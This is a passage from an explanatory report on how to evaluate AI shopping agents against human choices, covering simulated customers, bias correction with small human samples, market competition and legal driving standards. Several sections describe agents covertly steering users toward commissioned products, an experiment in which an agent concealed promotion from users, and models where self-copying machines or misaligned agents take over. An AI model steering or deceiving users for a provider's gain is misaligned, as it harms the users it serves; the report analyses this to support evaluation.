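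An evaluator can check a model of Maya's purchases by deleting the products' prices and features. If the model predicts nearly as well without them, it has mostly learned her habits and can't be relied on when the products change.

*Centaur: A model without a theory* argues that Binz and colleagues did not test Centaur severely enough and that the model lacks basic human limits. Jeffrey Bowers, a cognitive scientist at the University of Bristol, told O'Grady (2025) that Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, while people usually manage about seven, and that a prompt could make it respond in one millisecond. Marcel Binz describes Centaur as a way for researchers to try out experiments before running them on people, which is a more modest purpose than imitating a person completely. If an evaluator used a stand-in without these limits to learn how well people shop under time pressure or from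 memory, the agent's mistakes would look unusual by comparison.

The other criticisms concern explanation. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) describes Centaur as a model of behaviour without cognition, and argues that it could fit almost any data with statistical regularities. *Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* (2026) argues that Centaur predicts how a story about a participant continues, rather than taking part in the experiment itself. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues, 2026) found that on one well-known learning task, other language models came close to Centaur's accuracy without training on the task, using only a description of how it worked.

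Binz and colleagues argue that accurate predictions can help researchers find explanations. They looked for choices that Centaur predicted and a simple theory did not, then used these to improve the theory. According to the improved theory, people making one type of decision combine several rules of thumb instead of weighing all the evidence.

An evaluator can leave that argument to psychologists, since a stand-in is meant to predict how the story of Maya's shopping continues. Namazova and colleagues also accept that a simulator can be useful without explaining anything. Their serious objection is about generating whole sequences. Centaur's record supports using it to predict Maya's next purchase from her actual history, but not to generate a year of purchases.

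*Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) reaches a compatible conclusion, although its results were more favourable. It used Centaur's simulated choices to develop theories that also held for people. The paper suggests this worked because the task was close to Centaur's training data, gave no feedback and consisted of independent choices. It recommends turning to human participants as tasks move further from that data. Purchases are rarely independent, because someone who bought headphones yesterday is unlikely to buy another pair today.

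*Evaluating Customer Simulators* (2026) found that simulating whole conversations can expose faults that don't show in single replies. But when a simulated customer talks to a simulated assistant, either one could be making the conversation unrealistic. The paper therefore also tests the simulated customer's replies one at a time within real conversations.

### When the agent and the stand-in share a bias

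Many shopping agents and many simulated customers run on language models from the same few companies. If an agent and a simulated customer come from the same model family, they may make the same mistakes, and an evaluator would count those shared mistakes as agreement.

Suppose 55% of people choose the product with a "best seller" label, while the agent chooses it 75% of the time and a simulated customer 73%. The evaluator sees

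agent − stand-in = (agent − people) − (stand-in − people) = 20 − 18 = 2 points

The agent appears almost perfect, although it differs from people by 20 points. Running more simulations makes the wrong answer more precise but doesn't correct it. In Suleymanov's terms, if the stand-in's preferences are actually the agent's, an agent that completely ignores its user will look the same as one that always complies.

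High accuracy in the stand-in does little to protect later estimates from bias. Chen cites a result by Hullman and colleagues that correlated errors can bias these estimates by around 30% even when accuracy is 90%.

One check is to repeat the comparison with a model from another company. Chen did this because Claude models both simulated the customers and labelled their messages. When a DeepSeek model labelled 150 conversations instead, the gap between buyers and non-buyers was 0.35, compared with 0.30 for the Claude labeller. The result therefore did not depend on using Claude models for both tasks.

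The same study shows the limits of this check. When Chen used DeepSeek to play the customers instead, it had almost the same bias as Claude, with a gap of 0.33. Models from different companies learn from similar text and similar training, so they can agree with one another and still be wrong about people. Disagreement between model families is still a useful warning. A mixed logit fitted to human choices is less likely to share the agent's biases, but the only way to be sure is to compare it with people.

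### Correcting predictions with a small human sample

Human answers can also correct the model's errors. Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines many model predictions with a small number of human answers. It uses the human answers to remove the bias in the predictions, while the large number of predictions makes the resulting estimate more precise.

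Suppose the evaluator wants to know how often an agent's users would choose over-ear headphones. The evaluator draws 10,000 cases at random, each consisting of a user and a menu, and the model predicts the probability of choosing the over-ear pair in each. In a random 200 cases, the evaluator also asks the person. A human answer counts as 1 if the person chooses the over-ear pair and 0 if not. The estimate is

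estimate = average of all N predictions + average of (human answer − prediction) over the n cases with a human answer

If the 10,000 predictions average 0.70, and the 200 human answers are on average 0.06 lower than the predictions for the same cases, the estimate is

0.70 − 0.06 = 0.64

This works even if the model is inaccurate. If its predictions are all 0.10 too high, the first average is 0.10 too high and the second is 0.10 too low, so the error cancels on average. The model's accuracy affects only how precise the estimate is.

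The standard error has one part for each average:

standard error = √(σ_f² / N + σ_r² / n)

Here σ_f is the standard deviation of the predictions, and σ_r is the standard deviation of the differences between the human answers and the predictions. If these are 0.38 and 0.30,

√(0.38² / 10,000 + 0.30² / 200) = √(0.000014 + 0.000450) ≈ 0.022

With the 200 human answers alone, the standard error would be √(0.64 × 0.36 / 200), or about 0.034. The table compares the three methods, taking 0.64 as the average human answer:

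| Method | Estimate | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 predictions alone | 0.70 | 0.004 | 0.69 to 0.71 |
| 200 people alone | 0.64 | 0.034 | 0.57 to 0.71 |
| Both combined | 0.64 | 0.022 | 0.60 to 0.68 |

The predictions alone give by far the narrowest interval, but it is centered on the wrong value. The combined estimate is as precise as a survey of about 500 people would be without a model.

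Suppose the agent buys the over-ear pair 70% of the time. An evaluator using only the model would find no difference between the agent and its users. Using only the 200 people's answers, the evaluator would find a six-point difference, but its 95% interval would run from about −1 to 13 points, so it could be due to chance. Combining those answers with the model's predictions narrows the interval to about 2 to 10 points, which is enough to detect the bias that the agent and the model share.

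Nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the human sample. Even an unlimited number of predictions would lower the standard error only from 0.0216 to 0.0212. To estimate the share to within five percentage points, the evaluator needs about 140 human answers with this model and about 350 without it.

A bad model can make the estimate less precise than the human answers alone. If the predictions had the same spread but no relation to what people chose, the standard deviation of the differences would be about 0.61 and the standard error about 0.043. A later version of the method avoids this by multiplying every prediction by a weight, λ, in both averages. A weight of 1 gives the formula above, and a weight of 0 ignores the model. The best weight is

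λ = covariance of predictions and human answers / ((1 + n / N) × σ_f²)

In the headphone example, this is about 0.97, so weighting makes almost no difference. For the useless model, it is zero.

### When the correction fails

The correction is valid only if the people sampled represent the target population and choose in the target environment. Suppose the 200 people are all frequent online shoppers, who make up half of the agent's users. The model overestimates the average for this half by 0.06 and for the other half by 0.20. Its overall error is therefore 0.13, and the true average is 0.70 − 0.13 = 0.57. The evaluator would still report 0.64, with an interval from 0.60 to 0.68 that excludes the true average. If the sample includes some people from both groups, the evaluator can reweight the differences to match the population. If one group is missing, the evaluator cannot detect the error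 from the data.

The setting in which people choose matters for the same reason. If the 200 people answer a hypothetical survey, the method moves the predictions towards what people say they would buy, including any hypothetical bias. If they see photographs but the agent's users see a list recommended by an assistant, the correction applies to the wrong kind of choice. An old sample can also produce a wrong correction, because products, prices and the model may have changed since it was collected.

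The model also must not have been trained on the 200 answers. If it was, its errors on them will be unusually small, and so will the correction. An evaluator with little human data can divide the data into several parts and predict each part with a model trained on the others.

Here too, repeated answers from the same people give less information than answers from different people. If 20 people gave ten answers each, and the model's errors for the same person had a correlation of 0.3, the 200 answers would give as much information as about 54 independent ones. The standard error would be about 0.041 instead of 0.022.

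Correcting an average does not correct the predictions for each group or person. Subtracting Chen's overall error of 0.24 from every simulated customer's prediction would leave non-buyers about 0.16 too close to a purchase and put buyers about 0.15 too far from one. Telling the simulator that customers may lose interest has much the same result. To compare an agent with its users separately for cheap and expensive products, the evaluator needs enough human answers to estimate a correction for each, and needs Maya's own choices to judge whether the agent chose well for her.

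## Assuming the agent follows its user because competition demands it

An evaluator with no data on human choices can still judge an agent by assuming how its choices relate to the user's. The usual justification is competition, because an agent that kept buying the wrong things would lose its users to one that chose better.

The assumption has a weak and a strong form. In the weak form, the agent follows its user more often than not, so alpha is above one half. This is enough to tell which of two recovered sets of preferences is the user's when only the agent's choices are available. In the strong form, the agent makes the same choices as the user, so its purchase records can serve as the human reference.

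Suleymanov points out that the strong form can be true either because the agent shares its user's preferences or because it complies fully despite having different ones. In the first case, a small drift in the agent's preferences does little harm, however compliant the agent is. In the second, a small drop in compliance can do a lot of harm. In his example with four options, where the agent's ranking is the reverse of the user's, a fully compliant agent buys the user's least favourite option 8% of the time. This rises to 12% at an alpha of 0.9 and to 17% at 0.75.

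### The argument from market selection

Economists have long used competition to justify assumptions about behaviour they cannot observe. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), Armen Alchian imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random, when only one road has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road it is can predict where the surviving traffic will be, even though no traveller planned their route. In *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953), Milton Friedman argued that firms behave as if they maximised profit, because those that did not would be unlikely to stay in business for long. Applied to shopping agents, the argument is that an agent that has survived must be serving its users, so we need not look inside it or survey them.

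Alchian's claim was more modest than this. He argued that a firm survives by making some profit, even if it could make more, and that it only has to do better than its actual rivals. If every shopping agent on the market ignores its user 30% of the time, none of them will fail because of it.

Selection can also reward agents that profit in ways other than serving users. Hadfield and Koh describe an extreme case, a model by Ely and Szentes in which machines can make either goods for people or copies of themselves. If buyers cannot perfectly distinguish the machines that work properly from "mutants" that copy themselves faster, the mutants take over and human consumption falls to zero. Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, model agents that reproduce only if they take the rewarded action, and conclude that alignment depends on the environment that shapes the agents as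 well as on the objectives people give them. *Interactive Alignment* (2026) studies which principles could keep a population of agents aligned when following them is a competitive disadvantage. Alignment lasted longer when agents enforced the principles on one another, but it eventually collapsed.

Ordinary markets can fail in a milder way. In a 2006 model by Gabaix and Laibson, firms hide fees that careful customers avoid and other customers pay, and competition does not expose the fees. The same thing could happen with agents. Suppose an agent costs $20 per user per year to run, and the provider offers it for free but has it steer users towards products whose sellers pay the provider. Half of the users lose $40 a year to the steering, all of which goes to the provider, so the provider breaks even. The other half avoid the steering by spending $5 worth of effort on checking. An honest rival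 would have to charge $20, which would still be a good deal for the users who lose $40. But if the rival advertises by explaining how the steering works, those users learn to avoid it with $5 worth of effort and keep the free agent, so the rival pays for the advertisement and gains no customers.

### When steering pays

Suppose Maya's agent earns a 4% commission from shops. It gets $3.60 if it buys the $90 earbuds she wants, and $5.60 if it buys the $140 over-ear headphones, which are still within her limit. Steering her to the over-ear pair gains the provider $2, but she might notice and leave. Steering is profitable if

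g > q × V

where g is the gain from a steered sale, q is the chance that the user notices and leaves because of it, and V is the profit the provider expects from her future purchases. If q is 1% and V is $100, the expected loss is $1, so the provider should steer. It would have a reason to stop only if q rose above 2% or V above $200.

The same condition applies to a provider that steers every time. Let m be the profit on an ordinary purchase and r the chance, after each purchase, that the user leaves for some other reason. An honest provider earns m / r from each user, while one that always steers earns (m + g) / (r + q). The steering provider earns more exactly when g > qV, since V is m / r. If m is $2 after costs, r is 2%, g is $2 and q is 1%, the honest provider earns $100 per user and the steering one about $133. The steering provider can therefore spend more on attracting users, so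 competition for them favours it.

The condition omits Maya's own loss. She pays $50 extra for headphones that don't fit in her pocket so that the provider can earn $2, and this matters to the provider only if it makes her more likely to leave. Competition therefore protects users most from mistakes they can see, such as paying more than the shop next door charges, and least from mistakes they could discover only by knowing about products they were never shown. The provider can also gain by saving money. If it checks five shops instead of 50, it spends less on computing, and most users will never know what the other 45 had in stock.

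Steering every purchase should be easier to notice than steering one in ten, because a pattern emerges. Suppose the chance of losing the user after each purchase because of steering is k × s², where s is the share of purchases the provider steers and k is the chance if it steers all of them. With the same figures as before, the provider's profit per user in dollars is

(2 + 2s) / (0.02 + k × s²)

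If the agent otherwise follows its user, alpha is 1 − s. The most profitable policies are:

| Chance of losing the user per purchase if the provider always steers (k) | Most profitable share to steer | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 73% | 0.27 |
| 2% | 41% | 0.59 |
| 4% | 22% | 0.78 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.90 |

These numbers are invented, but they show how competition could support the weak form without supporting the strong one. Some steering is always worthwhile because occasional steering is so hard to notice, but steering most purchases stops being worthwhile once k exceeds 1.6%.

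A real provider would also choose which purchases to steer, favouring those with high commissions and little risk of discovery. Alpha would then be low for some products and close to 1 for others, whereas Suleymanov's model uses the same alpha for every menu. An evaluator who knows which products pay commissions should estimate alpha separately for the two groups.

### Whether users can tell

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) provides the most direct evidence. In two experiments, 2,012 people chose a book to receive, using either an ordinary search engine or a conversational AI agent. The researchers had secretly made a random fifth of the books "sponsored". People chose a sponsored book 22.4% of the time with the search engine, close to the 20% expected if promotion had no effect, and 61.2% of the time when an agent tried to persuade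 them. Labelling the books as sponsored made no significant difference. When the agent was told to conceal the promotion, people's accuracy at detecting it was below 10%. If one user in ten notices a steered purchase and one in ten of those leaves, q is 1%, as in the example. The experiments do not measure how many people would leave, or whether they would notice the steering after many purchases.

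Users may also start with the wrong idea of how an agent chooses. He, Shorrer and Xia (2026), in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, had 300 Americans make nine decisions about risk, waiting for money, sharing, and games against other people. The subjects then predicted what an AI chatbot would choose, on average, on behalf of a human user, and earned a bonus for each prediction within 10% of the right answer. They saw the exact instructions the chatbot had received. The chatbot was GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. These are some of the averages:

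| Decision | People chose | People predicted the AI would choose | GPT-4o chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens to bet, out of 100, on a 35% chance of tripling them | 32 | 36 | 12 |
| Tokens to bet, out of 200, on a 50% chance of getting back 2.5 times as many | 92 | 97 | 123 |
| Tokens to give a stranger, out of 100 | 27 | 32 | 49 |
| The same, if the stranger gets double | 29 | 33 | 64 |
| Smallest payment in 60 days worth taking over 150 tokens in 30 days | 300 | 282 | 175 |
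| Cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma | 57% | 51% | 10% |

People expected the AI to choose much as people do, and it didn't. The researchers measured this with

accuracy = |P − H| / (|P − H| + |P − A|)

where P is the average prediction, H the average human choice and A the AI's average choice. The result is 1 if people predict the AI perfectly and 0 if they predict that it will choose exactly as people do. It was between 0.08 and 0.20 for all nine decisions. Even this is generous for the first bet in the table. People predicted that the AI would bet more than they did when it actually bet far less, but the formula ignores the direction of the error and gives them 0.15.

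Individual subjects also expected the AI to act like them in particular. Someone who gave away ten tokens more than average predicted that GPT-4o would give away about 3.5 more than others predicted. This pattern also appeared for a sharing decision that the subjects had not faced, so they were not just repeating their earlier answers. Subjects with more experience of AI were no more accurate.

GPT-4o answered without reasoning and had no information about the user. Newer models may behave more as people expect. He and colleagues think people's tendency to expect an AI to resemble them will last longer, because it doesn't depend on how the AI behaves. Their subjects also got no feedback, whereas shoppers at least see the product that arrives.

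These mistakes can lead people to delegate too much. In the researchers' model, the loss from a bad choice is the square of the error. Suppose a user who chooses without looking into the details loses 1 on average, while an AI whose choices are off by 2.1 would lose her 4.41. If she perceives only half of the AI's error, she expects it to lose her 1.10, so she chooses for herself. If the provider then reduces the error to 1.9, she expects to lose 0.90 and delegates, unless learning the details herself would be a smaller burden. The provider gains a customer, but her actual loss is 3.61, so the improvement has left her worse off.

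Working closely with an agent does not necessarily correct the impression. In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, 12 people helped to build agents that answered questions about home energy use. Ten of them strongly agreed that their agent represented them well, one somewhat agreed and one strongly disagreed. But when people and their agents answered a separate set of questions, agreement between them was mixed. The agents never gave a neutral answer, although the people sometimes did. One question proposed slowing down electric car charging when renewable power was scarce. Whenever a person and their agent took opposite sides on it, the agent supported the proposal and the person opposed it.

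The participants could not see this pattern, because each saw only their own agent. They had also seen it tested on just a few questions, with corrections whenever it went badly wrong. Some decided the agent's answer was better than their own and changed their minds. The study is small, and people's views on unfamiliar energy policies change easily, so its results give a reason to distrust satisfaction ratings but don't show how often agents fail. They fit Ellis and Huang's finding that people were hardly better than chance at picking the agent that predicted them better.

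### Leaving, and who pays the provider

Users who notice a problem still need an alternative to switch to. *Evaluation of Agents under Simulated AI Marketplace Dynamics* (Kim, Salemi and colleagues, 2026) simulated ten users who chose among competing language models to answer factual questions. Users became more likely to return to a model after a correct answer and less likely after a wrong one. When the most accurate model, Qwen3, joined a market that already had six others, it got 36% of the questions. In another run, Qwen3 was there from the start and was already dominant when DeepSeek V3.2 joined. DeepSeek got 12.0% of the questions, slightly less than the 13.2% proportional to its accuracy, while Qwen3 got 58%, twice its proportional share.

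The paper presents this as a departure from fair competition, but strong selection for quality would look the same. Selection among the weaker models was less reliable. After Qwen3 joined, Llama 3.3 got fewer questions than GPT-OSS despite being nearly twice as accurate. Selection worked as well as it did partly because switching was free and the simulated users learned immediately whether each answer was right, whereas shoppers can seldom check a purchase so easily.

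Switching between real agents may be harder. *The Coasean Singularity?*, by Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, distinguishes between agents that users bring to each shopping platform and agents that the platform provides. A user's own agent can carry their preferences across platforms, but platforms may slow it down or block it. A platform's agent is convenient and has better access to the platform's data, but it may steer users towards the platform's interests and be difficult to leave.

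Lock-in makes users less likely to leave after noticing a problem, which lowers q, but it also makes them stay longer in general, which raises V. If it halves both q and r, the product q × V stays the same and steering becomes no more attractive. Lock-in makes steering more attractive when it mainly holds back users who have noticed something wrong, for example because only the old agent has years of their purchase history.

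How the provider makes money affects both sides of the condition. A provider paid only by subscription gains nothing from selling one product over another, and loses the subscription if the user leaves. A commission of the same percentage on every product still favours expensive products, as it did with Maya's headphones, and a flat fee per sale favours buying something over buying nothing. The worst case is a free agent that makes money only when it steers. An ordinary purchase then brings in no profit, so m and V are both zero, and any gain makes steering worthwhile. Shahidi and colleagues expect that if extra computing power stops improving agents much, providers may offer them free with advertising or bundle them with phones and delivery services. Some of the participants who designed their own energy agents saw the problem and said they would not trust an agent from an energy supplier.

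### How sellers respond

Even if providers compete to serve users well, sellers can respond in ways that take back some of the benefit. *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?* (Huang and Xiao, 2026) simulated a car rental market in which language models played the renters, their assistants and six rental companies. The contract had two avoidable charges: one for returning the car without enough fuel, which only the renter could prevent, and one for an add-on selected by default, which an assistant could cancel online. Half the renters received an assistant.

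Assistants that could cancel the add-on saved their users $13.7 per day on average when the companies could not change their terms, and $8.7 when the companies could. Companies that could adapt charged lower fees but raised their daily rates by about $4.4, which recovered roughly half of the lost fee income. Of the $8.7 saving, $5.0 came from lower bills and $3.7 came from assistants making sure that their users had a car, since renters without an assistant sometimes failed to finish booking and had to take taxis. People without assistants paid $0.4 more per day, a difference that was not distinguishable from zero.

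These assistants had no reason to steer anyone. Their users lost part of the saving even though the assistants were no less faithful, so a falling saving is not evidence of a falling alpha. Sellers can also prevent an agent from doing what its user wants. Assisted renters cancelled in time on 97% of rentals under ordinary conditions, but on 13% when a company accepted cancellations only by phone.

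The amounts are unreliable as forecasts. The simulated renters failed the researchers' own test of realism because they read the small print on 82.5% of days, while only 0.1% to 1% of real shoppers open a licence agreement. The results also depended heavily on which language model played the companies. When the researchers used a different model, 87% of the companies' offers had none of the avoidable fees.

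Because sellers respond to how agents buy, an agent can also do better by not choosing as its user would. Hadfield and Koh discuss models in which biased recommendations or mistaken purchases push prices down, in some cases by enough to leave consumers better off overall. If Maya would pay $140 for the over-ear pair but agents like hers refuse to pay more than $120, the manufacturer may have to cut its price. An evaluator would count each refusal as a mismatch, even though competition might reward agents for refusing.

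### Theoretical results in favour of the assumption

Some theory is more encouraging. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) studies how users could get the benefits of a perfectly aligned AI from several providers that are each misaligned. Its main condition is that the user's utility is close to some weighted average of the providers' utilities, or approximately in their convex hull.

Suppose Maya's utilities for the over-ear pair, the earbuds and the wired pair are 3, 5 and 2, and the manufacturer of each pair runs its own agent. (Utilities here are on an additive scale.) Each agent adds 4 to the utility of its own product and subtracts 2 from the others:

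| | Over-ear | Earbuds | Wired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-ear maker's agent | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| Earbud maker's agent | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| Wired maker's agent | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Average | 3 | 5 | 2 |

Each agent favours its own manufacturer's product, but the biases cancel out and the average is exactly what Maya wants. The paper has a similar example with drug companies whose AI models advise a doctor. It also argues that if each provider tries to match the user's preferences and misses at random, a large enough group of providers will probably surround those preferences even if none matches them exactly.

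The condition fails if the providers share a bias. Suppose all three agents earn more from expensive products and add 4 to the utility of the over-ear pair. Each agent then has utilities of 7, 5 and 2, and so does any weighted average of the three. Hadfield and Koh give a similar condition for market prices to keep reflecting what people want when agents do the buying. The agents' mistakes must be independent and average out to zero, and no consumer can have much effect on prices. Language models tend to recommend the same thing to everybody and to share some biases even when different companies make them, so independence is doubtful. Maya also gets no benefit from an average if she uses one agent and never compares it with the others.

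*Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026) extends this approach to many users. Its stronger condition is that each provider's utility is approximately a weighted sum of users' utilities, with no negative weights. Its weaker condition also covers providers that care about how many users take a particular action, such as buying a product, as long as each user's utility is close to some weighted combination of what the providers want. With these results, an evaluator can test the vague claim that competition helps by checking whether different providers' agents err in different directions.

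### Why successful purchases reveal so little

Even if the strong form is true and every agent buys exactly what its user would have bought, the purchase records may still not show what users value. *The Delegation Blind Spot* (Gupta, 2026) describes two customers who ask their agents to book a hotel. One wants quiet and the other wants to be near a meeting. At current prices the same hotel is best for both, so both agents book it. The booking platform cannot tell from the identical bookings whether to invest in soundproofing or in transport links.

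One of the paper's numerical examples fits this case. Suppose both kinds of customer book the hotel 80% of the time and something else 20% of the time. Compared with soundproofing, transport links would be worth 0.3 less to a customer who wants quiet and 0.5 more to one who wants to be near the meeting. If p is the share of customers who want to be near the meeting, the average advantage of transport links is

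−0.3 × (1 − p) + 0.5 × p

The records are the same whatever p is, so the advantage could be anywhere from −0.3 to 0.5, and more bookings would not narrow this interval. Compared with the better choice, a platform could lose up to 0.3 by choosing transport links and up to 0.5 by choosing soundproofing. It minimizes its worst-case expected loss by choosing transport links with probability 0.5 / 0.8 = 62.5%. That loss is then 0.1875, since 0.3 × 0.625 and 0.5 × 0.375 both equal that amount.

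Gupta also tested two language models acting for simulated customers with known preferences. One chose the best option 73% of the time and the other 56%. The purchase records were not enough to determine which of two investments customers would value more in any of the 36 comparisons. They were still not enough when a program that always chose the best option replaced the models, so more faithful agents would not have solved the problem. Part of the uncertainty came from the limited sample and a cautious statistical method, rather than from purchases being uninformative in principle.

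Recording what customers had asked for helped more. Three of nine comparisons had a clear answer when the models also reported which feature mattered most to each customer, and seven did when a simple program read the preferences directly from the customers' instructions. The customers were artificial and stated their priorities as exact numbers, which real users don't do.

This also weakens the argument from competition, because providers learn from the same kind of records. If an agent that is right about Maya's preferences and one that is wrong about them buy the same headphones this year, Maya and both providers see the same completed sale. The difference appears only when prices or products change. An evaluator should therefore keep the full set of options and the user's instructions with each purchase, and give more weight to purchases where users with different priorities would have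 chosen differently.

### Checking whether the weak form is reasonable

Competition is a poor reason to assume the strong form, since it would have to remove even the departures that users never notice. The weak form is reasonable if the following conditions hold, and an evaluator can check each of them cheaply:

| Condition | Cheap check |
|---|---|
| The provider earns about the same whichever product the agent buys | Read the provider's terms, then offer the agent 200 pairs of matched products in which only one pays a commission |
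| Users can tell when the agent chooses badly | Show 100 users their own agent's purchase and one that another user's agent made for a similar request, without saying which is which, and ask which they prefer |
| Users can leave without losing much | Give a rival agent a user's exported history and see how many of her next 20 purchases each agent predicts |
| Rival agents have different biases | Run 50 menus through agents from three providers with different sources of income, and look for departures from users' instructions that all three make |
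| Sellers let the agent do what a person could | Have a person and the agent each try to buy and cancel at the same 20 shops |

In the first check, an unbiased agent would choose the product that pays a commission about half the time, with a standard error of 3.5 percentage points, so a share above 57% is a warning sign. In the second check, users who can't tell the difference will prefer their own agent's purchase about half the time. With 100 users, a share below about 60% is consistent with users being unable to tell the difference.

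The conditions are most likely to hold for a subscription agent that buys things people purchase often and can judge quickly, such as groceries. They are least likely to hold for an agent that a shop offers for free and people use to buy mattresses or insurance, where commissions are large and a user may take years to discover a bad choice or never discover it. In the second case, a few real choices by users are better evidence of whether the agent follows them than any argument about the market.

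## Judging the agent by a legal standard of human conduct

Where competition gives an evaluator too little reason to trust an agent, the law might give more. It can define how a careful person would have acted, which provides a human reference without anyone having to observe such a person. It can also penalize departures from that reference heavily enough that an evaluator may assume the agent keeps to it. Lawmakers have defined the reference in most detail for automated driving. They have so far done little to define or enforce one for software that shops or negotiates.

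### The human driver in UN Regulation 157

UN Regulation 157, from the UN's Economic Commission for Europe, governs automated lane keeping systems, which drive a car along a motorway at up to 130 km/h and can ask the driver to take over. It entered into force in January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the UN treaty record. The regulation forbids the system to cause any collision that is "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". A collision counts as preventable if a simulated "competent and careful human driver" would have avoided it. A similar rule for shopping would excuse an agent that bought counterfeit headphones if a careful shopper would also have been fooled.

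The regulation offers two models of this driver and applies them to three emergencies: another vehicle cuts in, the vehicle ahead changes lane and reveals an obstacle, or the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly. In both models, the driver can brake but not swerve. These are the main parameters for a cut-in:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Notices the cut-in when | The other car's centre is more than 0.375 m from the middle of its lane | The other car moves sideways and the two paths could meet |
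| Time to judge the risk | 0.4 s | None |
| Delay before braking | 0.75 s | 0.75 s |
| Brakes if | A collision is less than 2 s away | The gap is shorter than a calculated safe distance |
| Strongest braking | 0.774g, or about 7.6 m/s² | 6 m/s² |

Suppose an automated car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h). A car in the next lane, 21 metres ahead and travelling at 10 m/s, starts to move into the automated car's lane at a sideways speed of 1.5 m/s. The gap between them closes at 10 m/s.

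In Model 1, the other car takes 0.375 / 1.5 = 0.25 seconds to drift far enough for the driver to notice. Judging the risk and starting to brake take another 1.15 seconds. After these 1.4 seconds, the gap is down to 7 metres and a collision is 0.7 seconds away, so the driver brakes.

Braking takes 0.6 seconds to reach full strength. During that time, the gap shrinks by 5.55 metres and the closing speed falls to 7.72 m/s. Removing the rest of the closing speed takes

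7.72² / (2 × 7.59) = 3.93 metres

The driver therefore needs about 9.5 metres and has only 7. The cars collide at a closing speed of about 22 km/h, so Model 1 classifies the collision as unpreventable.

Under Model 2, by contrast, the collision is preventable. If the cars are 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide, in lanes 3.5 metres wide, the other car will be in the automated car's way in 1.1 seconds. The automated car would need three seconds to get completely past it, so the two could collide. The driver reacts as soon as the sideways movement begins and starts braking 0.75 seconds later, with 13.5 metres left. At full braking, it takes about 11 metres to stop the gap from closing.

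The two models are only guidance, but the main text of the regulation also has a binding formula for cut-ins. If the other car's movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds, the system must avoid a collision when

time to collision > closing speed / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

The time to collision is measured when the other car's front tyre is 0.3 metres over the lane marking. In the example, this happens after 0.77 seconds, when a collision is 1.33 seconds away. This is above the formula's threshold of 1.18 seconds, so the system must avoid the collision even though Model 1's careful driver could not.

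Small changes in the assumed driver can change the verdict. Model 1's driver is 2.5 metres short of avoiding the collision, so cutting the total delay from 1.15 to 0.9 seconds would make it preventable. *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2024) reports that the regulation does not explain where its values for Model 1 come from, although a Japanese industry document gives some background.

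### Testing the legal driver against real ones

Olleja and colleagues checked both models against 38 real near-crashes in which a car cut in front of an American driver. They reconstructed each one from video, removed the driver's braking and let each model take over. Without any braking, 24 of the 38 would have ended in a collision.

Model 1 braked later than the real driver in 27 of the 34 cases in which it reacted, with a median delay of 0.5 seconds, and it crashed three times. All three crashes involved a car that moved across quickly. People react faster when a situation is more urgent, whereas Model 1 has the same delay every time. Model 2 never crashed, but it braked earlier than the real driver in 28 of 38 cases, by more than two seconds in five of them. It once braked for a car still two lanes away.

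Two thirds of the real drivers were under 35, compared with about a third of American licence holders, so they were not an especially careful group. However, the researchers selected events that ended without a collision, and left out those in which distraction had contributed or the driver had swerved. This favours the human drivers, though probably not by much, since only three of the 685 events in the original pool were crashes. The sample covers one kind of emergency, and the models' timing clearly differed from people's.

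If the reference driver reacts too slowly, the regulation excuses collisions that a careful person would have avoided. If it reacts to every small movement, it may avoid a collision only because it had already slowed down for no good reason, and the regulation would then demand more of the automated car than of a careful person. An earlier test used ordinary motorway driving, which contains few emergencies. A legal standard therefore needs the same checks as any other learned or assumed model of human choice, on the kind of decision the evaluator will use it for.

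### Britain's "careful and competent" standard

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 relies on a general standard instead of a mathematical model of a driver. The government must write a statement of safety principles that aims to make self-driving vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and to make British roads safer than they would otherwise be. The transport secretary must take particular account of the principles when deciding whether a vehicle can drive itself safely, and must report every year on how the vehicles perform.

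The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), published in June, contains draft safety principles. Under the draft, automated vehicles should be as safe as careful and competent drivers. The department considers this a higher standard than the average driver's, since the average includes people who are drunk or distracted. Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence thought it too low for machines. Others warned that a higher standard would delay vehicles that could already save lives, and industry respondents said that nobody had defined one. *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, by the law firm CMS, gives 9 September 2026 as the closing date for comments. The department does not appear to have published a final version by early December.

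The ten draft principles describe behaviour, such as anticipating hazards, adapting to the weather and acting predictably. Members of the public in government workshops also described careful driving in terms of behaviour rather than results. The British driving test agency has adapted its examiners' framework for automated vehicles. The Dutch vehicle authority, which is considering a similar assessment, defines the careful and competent driver as someone good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. An evaluator of shopping agents could similarly have experienced personal shoppers grade an agent's purchases.

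The Department for Transport rejected a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions, mainly because too little automated driving has taken place in Britain to test one. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2022) cites an estimate for the United States of one police-reported collision per half a million miles, with injuries in about 28% of them, or one injury collision per 1.8 million miles. A fleet would have to drive about 5.4 million miles without an injury collision to show with 95% confidence that its rate was lower, and further if it had any injury collisions.

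The draft also requires a developer that compares its vehicle with human drivers to use data from comparable places and circumstances. The data must represent British drivers who are sober, attentive and law-abiding, so developers could not simply reuse a comparison from Arizona.

### Waymo's always-attentive driver

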